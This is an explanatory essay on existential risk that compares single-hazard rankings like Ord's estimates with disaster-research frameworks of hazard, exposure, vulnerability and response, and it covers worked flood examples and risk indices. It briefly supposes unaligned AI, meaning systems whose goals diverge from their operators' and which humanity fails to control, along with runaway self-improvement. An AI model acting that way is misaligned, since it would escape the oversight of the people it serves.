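# Hazard, Vulnerability and Exposure in Existential Risk: Single Direct Causes and Interacting Failures

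## Existential risk and two ways of studying it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The dangers researchers discuss most often include asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. Nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe, so researchers have no past cases to count, and they draw on philosophy, climate science, biology, engineering and research on ordinary disasters. They disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, and about whether it would come from one overwhelming event or from several failures that make one another worse.

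### What a risk is

In everyday speech "risk" can mean a danger, the chance of a loss or the loss itself. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a stricter meaning. A risk analyst, they wrote, has three questions to answer: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. One set of answers makes a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), in which sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

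R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A hazard, by contrast, is only a source of danger. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance that eight billion people die and a certainty that 8,000 people die both give 8,000 expected deaths, but the first outcome would end the human species and the second would barely show in a year's mortality figures. They preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, and to draw it as a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level. Existential risk lies at the high-damage end of that curve.

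Their definition covers events that have never happened. They used "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. Any probability given for human extinction in the coming century is a degree of belief in this sense.

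Kaplan and Garrick also answered an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of accidents at nuclear power plants. Critics had argued that any list of scenarios is finite, so the analysts may have missed the one that matters. They proposed adding a category, "other", for every scenario nobody has thought of, and assigning it a probability based on whatever evidence is available. Kaplan and Garrick also asked that the categories be mutually exclusive, so that no event falls into two of them.

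### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a survey of the literature, gives two. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today, eighty times as many.

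Societal collapse is a rapid change after which society can no longer supply most people's material needs. Extinction means that every human dies, or that the few survivors cannot sustain themselves or reproduce. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an "existential catastrophe" in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes, which need not kill anybody. Bostrom's 2013 definition is similar but refers to the potential for "desirable" future development, and critics have asked who decides what is desirable.

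A nuclear war could cause some of these outcomes without the others. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people through famine, as smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for years. Other modellers expect much less smoke. With five billion deaths, the war would be a global catastrophe by either threshold, and society would very likely collapse across much of the world. Around three billion people would still be alive, so it would not be extinction. It would also not be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition if the survivors' descendants rebuilt over the following centuries.

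### The simple and the complex approach

In a 2022 talk, Gideon Futerman described two approaches to studying existential risk, which he called the simple and the complex paradigm. He was then studying how solar geoengineering (reflecting some sunlight away to cool the Earth) might raise or lower existential risk.

Researchers who take the simple approach list hazards, treat them as nearly independent and ask which is the largest. Then they look for workable remedies that few others are pursuing. They use forecasts, small models such as game-theoretic ones, thought experiments, and causal chains from a hazard to everyone's death. Institutions often also divide their work by hazard. A summer research programme that Futerman attended grouped its fellows under AI, climate change, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and everything else.

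Researchers who take the complex approach prefer to speak of one overall risk, to which hazards, people's exposure and vulnerability to them, and people's responses all contribute. They see food, finance, trade and climate as parts of one connected system, in which a modest shock can spread and grow. Since they doubt that anyone can predict such a system, they rely less on forecasting and more on what Futerman calls foresight. In one foresight exercise, experts work together to write many diverging storylines of the future. They don't assign probabilities to the storylines, because any storyline that detailed is almost certain not to come true. They hope to get a rough map of what could happen and to find weaknesses that recur across storylines.

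Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's research on how island nations would fare in a range of disasters illustrates what this approach can find. New Zealand produces plenty of food, but it moves that food by road and has closed its only oil refinery, so distribution depends on imported fuel. A ranking of hazards by size would probably miss this dependence.

Futerman called the simple approach incomplete rather than wrong, and compared it to Newtonian physics. Ord, whose work had been one of his main examples, replied that he likes to start with the simplest model and add complexity only where a glaring fault requires it. He was happy to wait for those who favour complex models to point to important results. The two camps are also not cleanly divided. Some people fear that AI systems will pass a threshold after which they improve themselves ever faster, with effects that nobody can trace in advance.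 As Futerman noted, this fear has the form of a complex argument but is most common among people who rank hazards.

### Ord's estimates

*The Precipice* contains the fullest ranking of this kind. Ord estimates the probability that each danger he lists will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates includes all of his figures.

| Cause of an existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ord's estimate |
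|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
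| Other anthropogenic (human-caused) risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

"Unaligned" AI means, roughly, AI whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. Ord groups natural pandemics with the human-caused risks because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread.

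If the individual human-caused risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of each risk, or about 18%. If they are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to about 19%. Ord's rounded total is one in six, or about 17%, and AI accounts for more than half of it.

Some of Ord's estimates combine two probabilities. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the coming century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end human potential at about 2%, which gives an overall risk of one in a thousand. For AI, he put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at 50%, and the chance that they then fail to stay in charge of their future at 20%. In both cases, the second probability depends on the world's ability to cope.

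The evidence is much better for some rows than for others. For natural hazards, it includes the record of human survival. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from the 200,000-year history of *Homo sapiens* that the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and likely below one in 87,000. At a constant rate of one in 14,000, a species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years. At one in 87,000, it would have about a one-in-ten chance.

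Neither AI nor engineered pathogens has a record like that. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished in 2026, argues that no validated model or method supports such estimates. The spread among estimates gives that argument some support. In a reply to Ord, James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, two hundred times lower than Ord's estimate, though he considered only one pathway and warned readers against taking his figure very seriously.

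Ord warns that his numbers are not completely objective. He means them to show the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird finds even this surprisingly confident, and suggests that one may reasonably remain unsure of the order of magnitude after years of research. Ord also assumed that humanity will take serious steps to reduce the danger. Without those steps, he thinks the total risk would be about twice as high.

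Two of the rows are catch-alls. Ord's "other" risks include dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes that spacecraft might bring back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. His entry for unforeseen risks serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. He puts these risks at one in thirty, about 33 times his estimate for either nuclear war or climate change. Futerman read this entry as an admission that the future is unpredictable. One could equally read it as evidence that a list of hazards can allow for surprises, although a single number doesn't show what the surprises would be or how they might combine with the dangers already listed.

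In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord revised his views on whether some risks had risen or fallen, but gave no new figures. He judged the existential risk from climate change to be lower than he had thought. Emissions were heading well below the worst pathway that scientists had modelled, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with the last US–Russian arms treaty close to expiry. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear overall direction. He said he had rounded most of his original estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far. In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a podcast episode from The Generalist,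 he still puts the total risk at roughly one in six for this century.

### The question in dispute

Anders Sandberg has pictured the dangers as a network with a densely connected core and an outer edge of hazards with few links. The core calls for the complex approach, while researchers can study the hazards at the edge one at a time. He and Futerman left open the question of where in the network most of the danger lies.

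Let E be an existential catastrophe within some period, such as the next hundred years. Some scenarios that lead to E are direct, meaning that one hazard is enough by itself and acts through a short causal chain. In the rest, several failures interact, and none of them would have been enough alone. The dispute is about P(direct | E), the probability that the catastrophe, if it happened, would be direct. If this probability is above one half, a single hazard is a more likely route to catastrophe than interacting failures.

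This question is narrower than whether interactions make disasters worse. Most global catastrophes could result from interacting failures even if most existential catastrophes did not. Answering it would not settle where governments should spend money, because that also depends on which dangers they can do something about.

A scenario can involve interacting failures even when a single hazard directly causes the final catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a world too damaged by nuclear war to muster the resources to divert an asteroid. An undamaged civilisation would have diverted it, so by the test just given this is a case of interacting failures, though a list like Ord's would naturally put it under asteroids.

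The answer may also depend on which outcome E stands for. A catastrophe causes extinction only if it eliminates people in every environment they inhabit. Permanent collapse can leave millions alive, provided their descendants never rebuild, and a lasting dystopia requires no disaster in the ordinary sense. There is no reason to expect the same mix of direct and interacting scenarios for all three outcomes. Futerman also used a definition of existential risk that includes the collapse of civilisation even if it is not permanent, whereas Ord counts a collapse only if humanity never recovers. They could therefore disagree about P(direct | E) even if they agreed on every fact about the world.

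Published probabilities need the same care, because they can refer to different outcomes. A survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median of 19% for extinction before 2100. This is close to Ord's one in six, but extinction is only one of the outcomes that Ord includes. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that a group of AI forecasting systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5%. These forecasts are for global catastrophe over a shorter period, so they do not give a probability of extinction. In a speech on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), a minister described extinction as the complete loss of the species, with no survivors, and then mistakenly gave Ord's one in six as its probability. Ord's figure also covers collapses and dystopias in which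 a great many people remain alive.

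## Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Most rows of Ord's table name a hazard, such as an asteroid, an eruption or a war. Researchers who study ordinary disasters also begin with hazards, but they don't expect a hazard alone to explain the death toll. Earthquakes of the same strength can kill a few dozen people in one country and tens of thousands in another. To explain the difference, researchers look at how many people were exposed to the shaking, how well their buildings withstood it, and what people did before and afterwards.

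### The four components

The UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed a common vocabulary for disaster risk that an intergovernmental expert group had drafted the year before. It defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in places prone to the hazard. Vulnerability is the set of physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets susceptible to the hazard's effects. Response is what people do directly before, during or immediately after a disaster to save lives and meet basic needs. The vocabulary also includes capacity, which is the strengths and resources a community can use to manage risk, such as skilled staff and working institutions.

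Suppose an earthquake strikes a town. The shaking is the hazard, and everyone in the area that shakes is exposed to it. Their vulnerability depends largely on their buildings, since a steel-framed block may survive shaking that brings down an unreinforced brick house. The response includes neighbours digging through the rubble and surgeons treating the injured.

The easiest way to tell the components apart is to change one and hold the others fixed. If the earthquake comes at noon on a school day instead of at midnight, the ground shakes just as hard and the school's walls are just as weak, but exposure is higher because hundreds of children are inside. If the council had braced the walls, the children would be equally exposed but less vulnerable. If an inspector wrongly declares the damaged school safe and an aftershock collapses it on the returning pupils, the response has led to deaths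 that the first shock did not cause.

Some earlier researchers counted exposure as part of vulnerability. PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk, explains that experts now separate the two because a person can be exposed without being susceptible, like the tenant of the steel-framed block. A house can also be vulnerable without being exposed, if it is flimsy but stands in a region without earthquakes.

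The boundary between vulnerability and capacity is less settled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s 2012 chapter *Determinants of Risk* names hazard, exposure and vulnerability as the determinants, but not capacity, which it covers in a separate section. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance note for IPCC authors, lists early warning systems under vulnerability, whereas the UN definitions would allow them under capacity. The difference hardly matters in a description, but an analyst who enters the same warning system under both headings in a calculation counts it twice.

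The UN group also excluded armed conflict from its definition of a hazard, reasoning that humanitarian law and national legislation already deal with it. Nuclear war is not a hazard by that definition, but researchers on existential risk use the word more broadly.

Reisinger and colleagues insist that "risk" refer to consequences for people or ecosystems, never to a physical event alone. Researchers who find only that rivers will flood more often should report more frequent floods, not higher flood risk. Damage could fall even as floods become more frequent, if people move away from the river or build better defences. River management has already reduced flood risk in many parts of the world.

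### Disasters that are not simply natural

The idea that people help cause their own disasters is much older than the terminology. After an earthquake and tsunami destroyed Lisbon in 1755, Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote to Voltaire that nature had not packed the city's tall houses so closely together. He thought fewer people would have died if they had lived further apart.

Academics took up the argument in the 1970s. In 1976 Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters" in *Nature*. They argued that disasters had become more frequent over the previous half-century without any geological or climatic change large enough to explain the increase. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable, especially in poor countries.

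Their premise about the climate no longer holds. PreventionWeb's *Stop blaming the climate for disasters* points out that human-caused climate change has made many floods, droughts and heatwaves more likely and more intense. But vulnerability is still worth studying when hazards change, because equal hazards do very unequal harm, as the earthquake record shows.

The best-known model to come out of this work is the pressure-and-release model, which Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues (2004) set out in *At Risk*, a book first published in 1994. They trace vulnerability back through three stages:

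- Root causes are the long-standing economic and political arrangements that decide who owns land and who holds power. The book often finds them in the colonial past.
- Dynamic pressures are the processes through which root causes affect particular groups, such as rapid migration to cities.
- Unsafe conditions are the specific weaknesses present when the hazard arrives, such as badly built houses on unstable ground.

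In the pressure and release model, a disaster happens when a hazard meets unsafe conditions. Both create the "pressure", and the "release" comes from reducing vulnerability, since nobody can stop a hazard such as an earthquake.

The book's account of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding grain varieties from the 1960s, fits this scheme. Where land was already unequally divided, the larger farmers gained most from the new grain. Poorer villagers lost access to common land and came to depend on farm wages, which a flood or drought could cut off. Some had little choice but to move to low-lying coasts or squat in poorly built housing in towns. In 2001, an earthquake killed many thousands of people in housing of that kind in the Indian town of Bhuj. Explaining their deaths requires understanding why they lived in such housing as well as what caused the earthquake.

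Wisner and colleagues treat vulnerability as dependent on the hazard, not as one fixed quantity or another word for poverty. A new road may bring food into a village during a drought, making the villagers less vulnerable to famine. The same road may also take away the young adults who used to maintain the terraces and repair the houses, leaving those who stay more vulnerable to soil erosion and earthquakes. A change that protects people against one hazard can therefore increase the harm from another.

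Each link in the chain is harder to test the further back an analyst traces it. Unequal landholding, for example, precedes many outcomes, most of which are not disasters. Fraser (2023) looked back on a project that applied a version of the model to coastal disasters. It found that the project had added evidence on how institutions shape even small disasters, but had left open how best to study root causes.

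The model's inventors also acknowledged limits of scale. They excluded mass extinctions as beyond the present scale of human systems, and nuclear war because people produce it directly. They regarded the greatest pandemics as limiting cases, because the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death apparently killed with little distinction between social groups. The model best explains why one group dies while its neighbours survive. When a hazard kills most of the people it reaches, rich and poor alike, differences between groups explain less of the outcome, although weaknesses that every group shares could still matter.

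### Risk as a product

Researchers often compress the framework into an equation. The FIU Extreme Events Institute, at Florida International University, traces the simplest version, disaster risk = hazard × vulnerability, to the 1994 edition of *At Risk*. With exposure as a separate factor, it becomes:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The UN group more cautiously called disaster risk a "function" of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, without saying that these factors are multiplied together.

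The product has a definite meaning only if each factor has a unit. Suppose a river has a 1% chance of flooding a valley in any year, 100,000 people live in the valley, and a flood kills 0.2% of the people it reaches. Then:

0.01 floods a year × 100,000 people × 0.002 deaths per person = 2 expected deaths a year

Halving any factor halves the risk. Moving 50,000 people out of the valley would save as many lives on average as halving the death rate with better shelters, or halving the chance of a flood with a dam. If any factor is zero, so is the risk. When a writer uses the equation without units, it usually conveys only this last property, that a disaster requires both a hazard and people in its path.

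Real floods vary in depth, and deep water kills a much larger share of people than shallow water. Catastrophe models, which insurers and governments use to estimate losses, therefore replace the single death rate with a damage curve. A modeller first simulates thousands of possible floods, each with its own yearly probability, and works out how deep the water would be at every address. Next comes a database of the people and buildings at those addresses. The damage curve then converts each depth into the share of people killed or the share of a building's value lost. If pⱼ is the yearly probability of flood j, Eⱼ the number of people it reaches, hⱼ its depth and D the damage curve, then:

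expected deaths a year = Σ pⱼ × Eⱼ × D(hⱼ)

In the table below, three invented floods replace the single flood. Each reaches the same 100,000 people, and their probabilities still add up to 1%.

| Depth of flood | Yearly probability | Death rate from the curve | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.80% | 0.025% | 25 | 0.2 |
| 2 m | 0.15% | 0.2% | 200 | 0.3 |
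| 4 m | 0.05% | 3% | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| **Any flood** | **1.00%** | **0.2% on average** | **200 on average** | **2.0** |

The total is still two deaths a year, but three-quarters of it now comes from a flood with a one-in-2,000 yearly chance. An analyst who used only the average depth of 0.9 metres would estimate about 0.7 deaths a year, roughly a third of the true figure. This estimate uses a death rate of about 0.07%, taken from a straight line between the first two points of the curve. It is too low because the curve steepens with depth, so the rare deep flood causes a disproportionate share of the deaths.

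Modellers also have the least evidence for the steep end of the curve. They fit damage curves to engineering tests, expert judgement and past disasters, few of which were extreme. If the true death rate at four metres were 6% instead of 3%, the expected toll would rise from 2 to 3.5 deaths a year. Doubling the rate for the shallowest flood would add only 0.2 deaths a year.

### Where multiplication misleads

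Multiplying three averages gives the right answer only if the factors are independent of one another, and in a disaster they often aren't. Suppose a flood in the valley reaches 50,000 people half the time and 150,000 the other half, depending on the season. In the smaller flood the hospitals cope, and 0.1% of those affected die. In the larger one patients fill the corridors, and 0.3% die. The average number of people affected is still 100,000 and the average death rate is still 0.2%, so the equation still predicts 200 deaths per flood. The smaller flood actually kills 50 people and the larger one 450, which is 250 on average. In general, for exposure E and death rate V:

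average of (E × V) = average of E × average of V + covariance of E and V

The covariance measures how much the two rise and fall together. Here it is 50 deaths, which an analyst who multiplies the averages leaves out.

Changing one factor can also change another. If a town builds a flood bank, people may feel safe enough to settle behind it, a pattern geographers call the levee effect. Suppose the bank halves the yearly chance of a flood to 0.5% while the valley's population doubles to 200,000. The product is still two expected deaths a year, but a flood that overtops the bank would now kill 400 people instead of 200.

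Kaplan and Garrick's criticism of expected values applies here too. An average of two deaths a year could describe a road junction where two people die every year, or the four-metre flood that could drown 3,000 in a night. Local experience is a poor guide to the second kind of danger, because most valleys like this would have no record of the flood that accounts for most of their risk. If each year is independent, the valley has about a 60% chance of going fifty years without any flood, and about a 98% chance of going that long without the four-metre one.

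*The need for a new narrative*, a paper for the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), takes the objection further. It argues that global systemic risks are poorly suited to ever more precise assessment, and that nobody should trade existential threats off against other goals. Its alternatives include a version of the precautionary principle and fixed limits that policy may not cross. These would stop policymakers from discounting an enormous loss because its probability is small. But a government would still have to judge which activities could plausibly cross a limit, which involves at least a rough estimate of probability.

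### Turning indicators into a score

For most countries and hazards, nobody has the data for a full catastrophe model. Instead, aid agencies and governments often use composite indices, which combine many national statistics into one number. The INFORM Risk Index, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre develops with UN agencies and other partners, ranks countries by their risk of humanitarian crises that could overwhelm their ability to respond.

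INFORM's analysts collect dozens of indicators, such as the number of people living in earthquake zones, measures of poverty and the number of doctors per head. They rescale each one to run from 0 to 10 and combine the results, step by step, into three scores. One covers hazard and exposure together, another covers vulnerability, and the third covers lack of coping capacity. They multiply the three and take the cube root:

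risk score = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

This is a geometric mean. It has the same multiplicative form as the risk equation, but its result is a position on a scale, not a number of deaths, so a score of 6 does not mean twice as many deaths as a score of 3.

Very different countries can receive the same overall score. A country that scores 9 for hazard and exposure, 3 for vulnerability and 1 for lack of coping capacity has an overall score of 3, the cube root of 9 × 3 × 1. So does a country that scores 3 on every dimension. The first is a well-organised country in a dangerous place, while the second faces moderate hazards with moderate defences. A government would want different policies for each, but would have to look at the separate scores to see why.

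The equal weights are also a choice, since no count of deaths establishes that the three dimensions matter equally. Each has the same exponent, so doubling any one of them raises the score by about 26%. Averaging at the lower levels lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a good telephone network can partly make up for poor access to healthcare in the score, even though it doesn't treat injuries. Poverty can count twice, since poor countries tend to score badly on both vulnerability and coping capacity. National averages hide local risks, such as those facing a slum on the floodplain of a rich city. INFORM has subnational versions for some countries and regions, which reduce this problem.

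Such choices affect which countries rank highest, as a comparison with the WorldRiskIndex shows. A German alliance of aid organisations publishes that index with Ruhr University Bochum. Its analysts multiply exposure to natural hazards by vulnerability and take the square root, so exposure has half the weight rather than the third it has in INFORM. They don't count conflict as a hazard, whereas INFORM does. In recent editions the WorldRiskIndex has ranked the Philippines first, with its typhoons, earthquakes and crowded coasts, while INFORM has placed countries at war, such as Somalia, at or near the top. Each ranking is reasonable for its purpose, but both depend on these choices as well as on the risks countries face.

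### Response and interacting risks

None of these calculations has a separate term for how people respond to a danger. Reisinger and colleagues explain that earlier IPCC assessments, at least in their headline messages, dealt mostly with risks from the impacts of climate change. For the Sixth Assessment, the panel revised its definition of risk to include risks from human responses to climate change. A policy might fail to achieve its aim, or might succeed but do damage elsewhere. For example, planting large areas with bioenergy crops may cut emissions but raise food prices.

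Reisinger and colleagues add that the hazard–exposure–vulnerability scheme generally doesn't fit risks of this second kind, because a flood or heatwave may play no direct part in them, as when an investor loses money on an untested technology. They also reserve "risk" for harm that is uncertain. They call the increase in electricity demand from more air conditioning a trade-off because it is certain to happen.

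*A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) added response as a fourth determinant of risk, alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Several of these researchers had also worked on the guidance note. The UN uses "response" to mean emergency action around a disaster. The paper uses it much more broadly, to include long-term policies, measures in other sectors that unintentionally affect the risk, and the decision to do nothing.

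Caribbean fishing communities illustrate the reason for adding response to hazard, exposure and vulnerability. As warming reduces catches in the open sea, small-scale fishers turn to shallow water, where some of their methods damage coral reefs. Reefs absorb on average 97% of the energy of incoming waves, so the fishers' response to smaller catches can leave their own villages more exposed to the next hurricane. An assessment that treated the villages' exposure as fixed would leave out this effect.

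Simpson and colleagues sort assessments into three categories of increasing complexity. They use "driver" for a single component of a determinant, such as temperature within hazard or income within vulnerability.

| Category | What the analyst considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One driver for each determinant | Heat buckling a railway line |
| 2 | Several drivers that interact, within and between determinants | Heat, drought and wind feeding a wildfire near poorly planned settlements |
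| 3 | Several risks that interact | A water shortage that also threatens a city's finances |

The European heatwave of 2018 illustrates the first two categories. In a category 1 study of the railways, the hazard is the heat, the vulnerability is the temperature the rails can withstand, and the exposure is how long they stay in the heat. The response is the restriction of shipping on rivers that were running low, which removed an alternative to rail.

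A category 2 study would cover more of what happened that summer. An early spring had produced extra vegetation, which dried out the soil faster than usual. Heat, drought and strong winds then led to severe wildfires. More than 100 people died in the Attica region of Greece, where poor planning and badly coordinated evacuation worsened the harm. Interactions can also reduce harm. The weather pattern that dried out northern and central Europe brought more rain to the south, where good harvests partly made up for the losses and helped prevent a jump in food prices.

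Category 3 covers cases where one risk changes another. In 2020, people in parts of India, Bangladesh, Fiji and the United States had to evacuate from floods and cyclones while under pandemic instructions to stay at home or keep apart. Each instruction was sensible for its own hazard, but many people could not follow both.

Simpson and colleagues' longest example is the drought in Cape Town from 2015 to 2018, which greenhouse gas emissions had made about three times more likely. By early 2018 the city of four million people was preparing for "day zero", when its water might run out. Officials had been slow to act, partly because declaring a disaster carried political risks. Wealthier households paid for private water supplies and stopped buying from the city, which cut its income just as it needed money for desalination and groundwater. City planners had not considered this combination in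 their scenarios. Looking at the risks together also pointed to clearing invasive plants from the river catchments, which was the most cost-effective way to add water and reduced the danger of wildfire, protected native species and created jobs.

Analysts can use the framework to decide where to look for interactions, but it has no rule for estimating how much those interactions add to a risk. Simpson and colleagues accept that the effects are sometimes small. They chose their cases to illustrate the categories, so the cases cannot show how often a category 1 study would have been good enough. Cape Town never reached day zero, because people cut their water use sharply and the rains returned in mid-2018.

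## What exposure and vulnerability mean for humanity as a whole

Disaster researchers use exposure and vulnerability to explain why a hazard kills some people and spares others. It is less obvious what the two ideas add when the outcome is the end of humanity. The legal scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024, first published in 2018) that the two ideas add a great deal. They thought researchers had concentrated too much on sudden events that could kill everyone directly. They used the term "boring apocalypse" for a slower route, in which ordinary weaknesses in technology, institutions and culture bring civilisation down without any spectacular hazard.

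### Existential hazards and existential vulnerabilities

Liu and colleagues began with the familiar product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, which they used only to show that the three are related. In their shorthand, the hazard is the cause of death, the vulnerability is the manner of dying, and exposure is where the two meet. Their definition of exposure is looser than the UN's, which covers people and property in a hazard's path, and it lets them count the internet and deforestation as exposures.

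An existential hazard is one that could bring about extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, by itself. Liu and colleagues hold that such a hazard is sufficient for that outcome but not necessary. The "sufficient" part is true almost by definition. They express the "not necessary" part, which is open to dispute, by moving the word "existential" from one term to another:

existential risk = existential hazard × vulnerability × exposure

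existential risk = hazard × existential vulnerability × exposure

An existential catastrophe could come from a hazard so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, or from an ordinary hazard that strikes a world too fragile to withstand it. The framework also allows for an "existential exposure". Even in a fragile world, something has to trigger the collapse, but the trigger could be minor, or could consist of many small events that nobody notices.

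Liu and colleagues draw their evidence from historians of collapse. Jared Diamond described slow declines with several interacting causes, while Niall Ferguson argued that a civilisation can look stable for a long time and then fall after a slight disturbance. Older civilisations were largely separate, so each fell alone, but Liu and colleagues worry that today's societies are so closely connected that they could fall together.

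These cases support the idea that a modest shock can destroy a fragile society. However, none of the collapses ended humanity or stopped new societies from forming, so applying them to existential catastrophe relies on analogy. Liu and colleagues suggest that the slower routes may be more likely than the direct ones, but they give no probabilities. They make a case that P(direct | E) is below one, which few people would deny, but not that it is below one half.

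### Four kinds of vulnerability and exposure

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human. Passive ones result from failing to act, active ones from acting carelessly, and intentional ones from deliberately keeping a danger in place. The last three correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. They sort exposures into the same four categories, except that "passive" means that social arrangements create the exposure indirectly and "active" means that they create it directly.

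| Kind | A vulnerability | An exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Human bodies need a steady supply of food, water and air | Everyone lives on a planet that asteroids can hit |
| Passive | No asteroid defence programme is in place | Economic activity changes the climate |
| Active | Electricity grids are centralised and alike, so one solar storm could disable many of them | Farmers and builders clear forests |
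| Intentional | Nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false | Governments keep nuclear weapons to deter their enemies |

Governments sometimes keep a vulnerability on purpose. A government that waits to confirm an attack may lose its missiles before it can use them, so it keeps them ready to launch and accepts a higher chance of accidental war. People also choose exposure for reasons that have little to do with safety. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans and gave residents incentives to return, although it knew the city would remain unsafe.

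Passive and active vulnerabilities can each be built, institutional or cultural. Built vulnerabilities lie in technology and infrastructure, institutional ones in how governments and markets work, and cultural ones in what people do and believe. A public that laughs at disaster scenarios has a passive cultural vulnerability, because ridicule discourages people from preparing.

The scheme is most useful for finding remedies. Parliaments can fund asteroid defence and states can agree by treaty to take missiles off alert, though no law can remove the human need for food. The scheme is less useful for measuring risk, because one danger can be counted under several headings. AI, for example, appears under both vulnerability and exposure. Nuclear weapons appear as an exposure, though most researchers would call them a hazard.

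### When everyone is exposed

Vacuum decay is the extreme case. Physicists have considered the possibility that empty space is not in its most stable state. If it isn't, a bubble of more stable space could form somewhere and expand at nearly the speed of light. The laws of physics inside would be different, and human chemistry would stop working. Nobody could see the bubble coming, hide from it or survive it. If P(H) is the probability that a bubble reaches Earth, then exposure and vulnerability both equal one:

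P(extinction) = P(H) × 1 × 1 = P(H)

Liu and colleagues accept that for a small group of hazards like this, vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. Only preventing the hazard would help, for example by not running a physics experiment that could cause it. If the hazard were natural, nobody could prevent it.

A pandemic is different, because a pathogen has to travel from one person to another. If a pathogen killed everyone it infected, and infected 99.9% of a population of eight billion, eight million people would survive. That would be a global catastrophe, but infecting the remaining 0.1% as well would mean extinction. An estimate of average exposure would hardly distinguish between these outcomes. Humanity's survival would depend on whether the pathogen missed a group large enough, and well enough supplied, to carry on.

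Groups that might escape exposure to an outbreak include people on remote islands, submarine crews and peoples who avoid outside contact, such as the Sentinelese of the Andaman Islands. The crew of a missile submarine that sailed before the outbreak would be safe while at sea, but it numbers only a hundred or so and would run short of food after a few months. The Sentinelese can feed themselves indefinitely. They are less exposed than almost anyone, but probably also more vulnerable, because isolated peoples tend to lack immunity to common diseases.

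*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents on where people might best withstand global catastrophes, reports that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during Covid-19, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. (Excess deaths are deaths above the usual number.) Islands did better even though they generally scored worse on health security, a measure of how well a country can prevent, detect and treat outbreaks. This suggests that lower exposure, rather than better medicine, accounted for much of the difference.

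Geography only partly explains why some places had fewer Covid-19 deaths. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, many of them islands, had slightly fewer deaths than usual, while other places had 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not on the mainland. These are correlations, and Covid-19 was mild compared with any disease that could threaten the human species. A pathogen that spread for weeks before causing symptoms might reach islands before anyone knew to close the borders.

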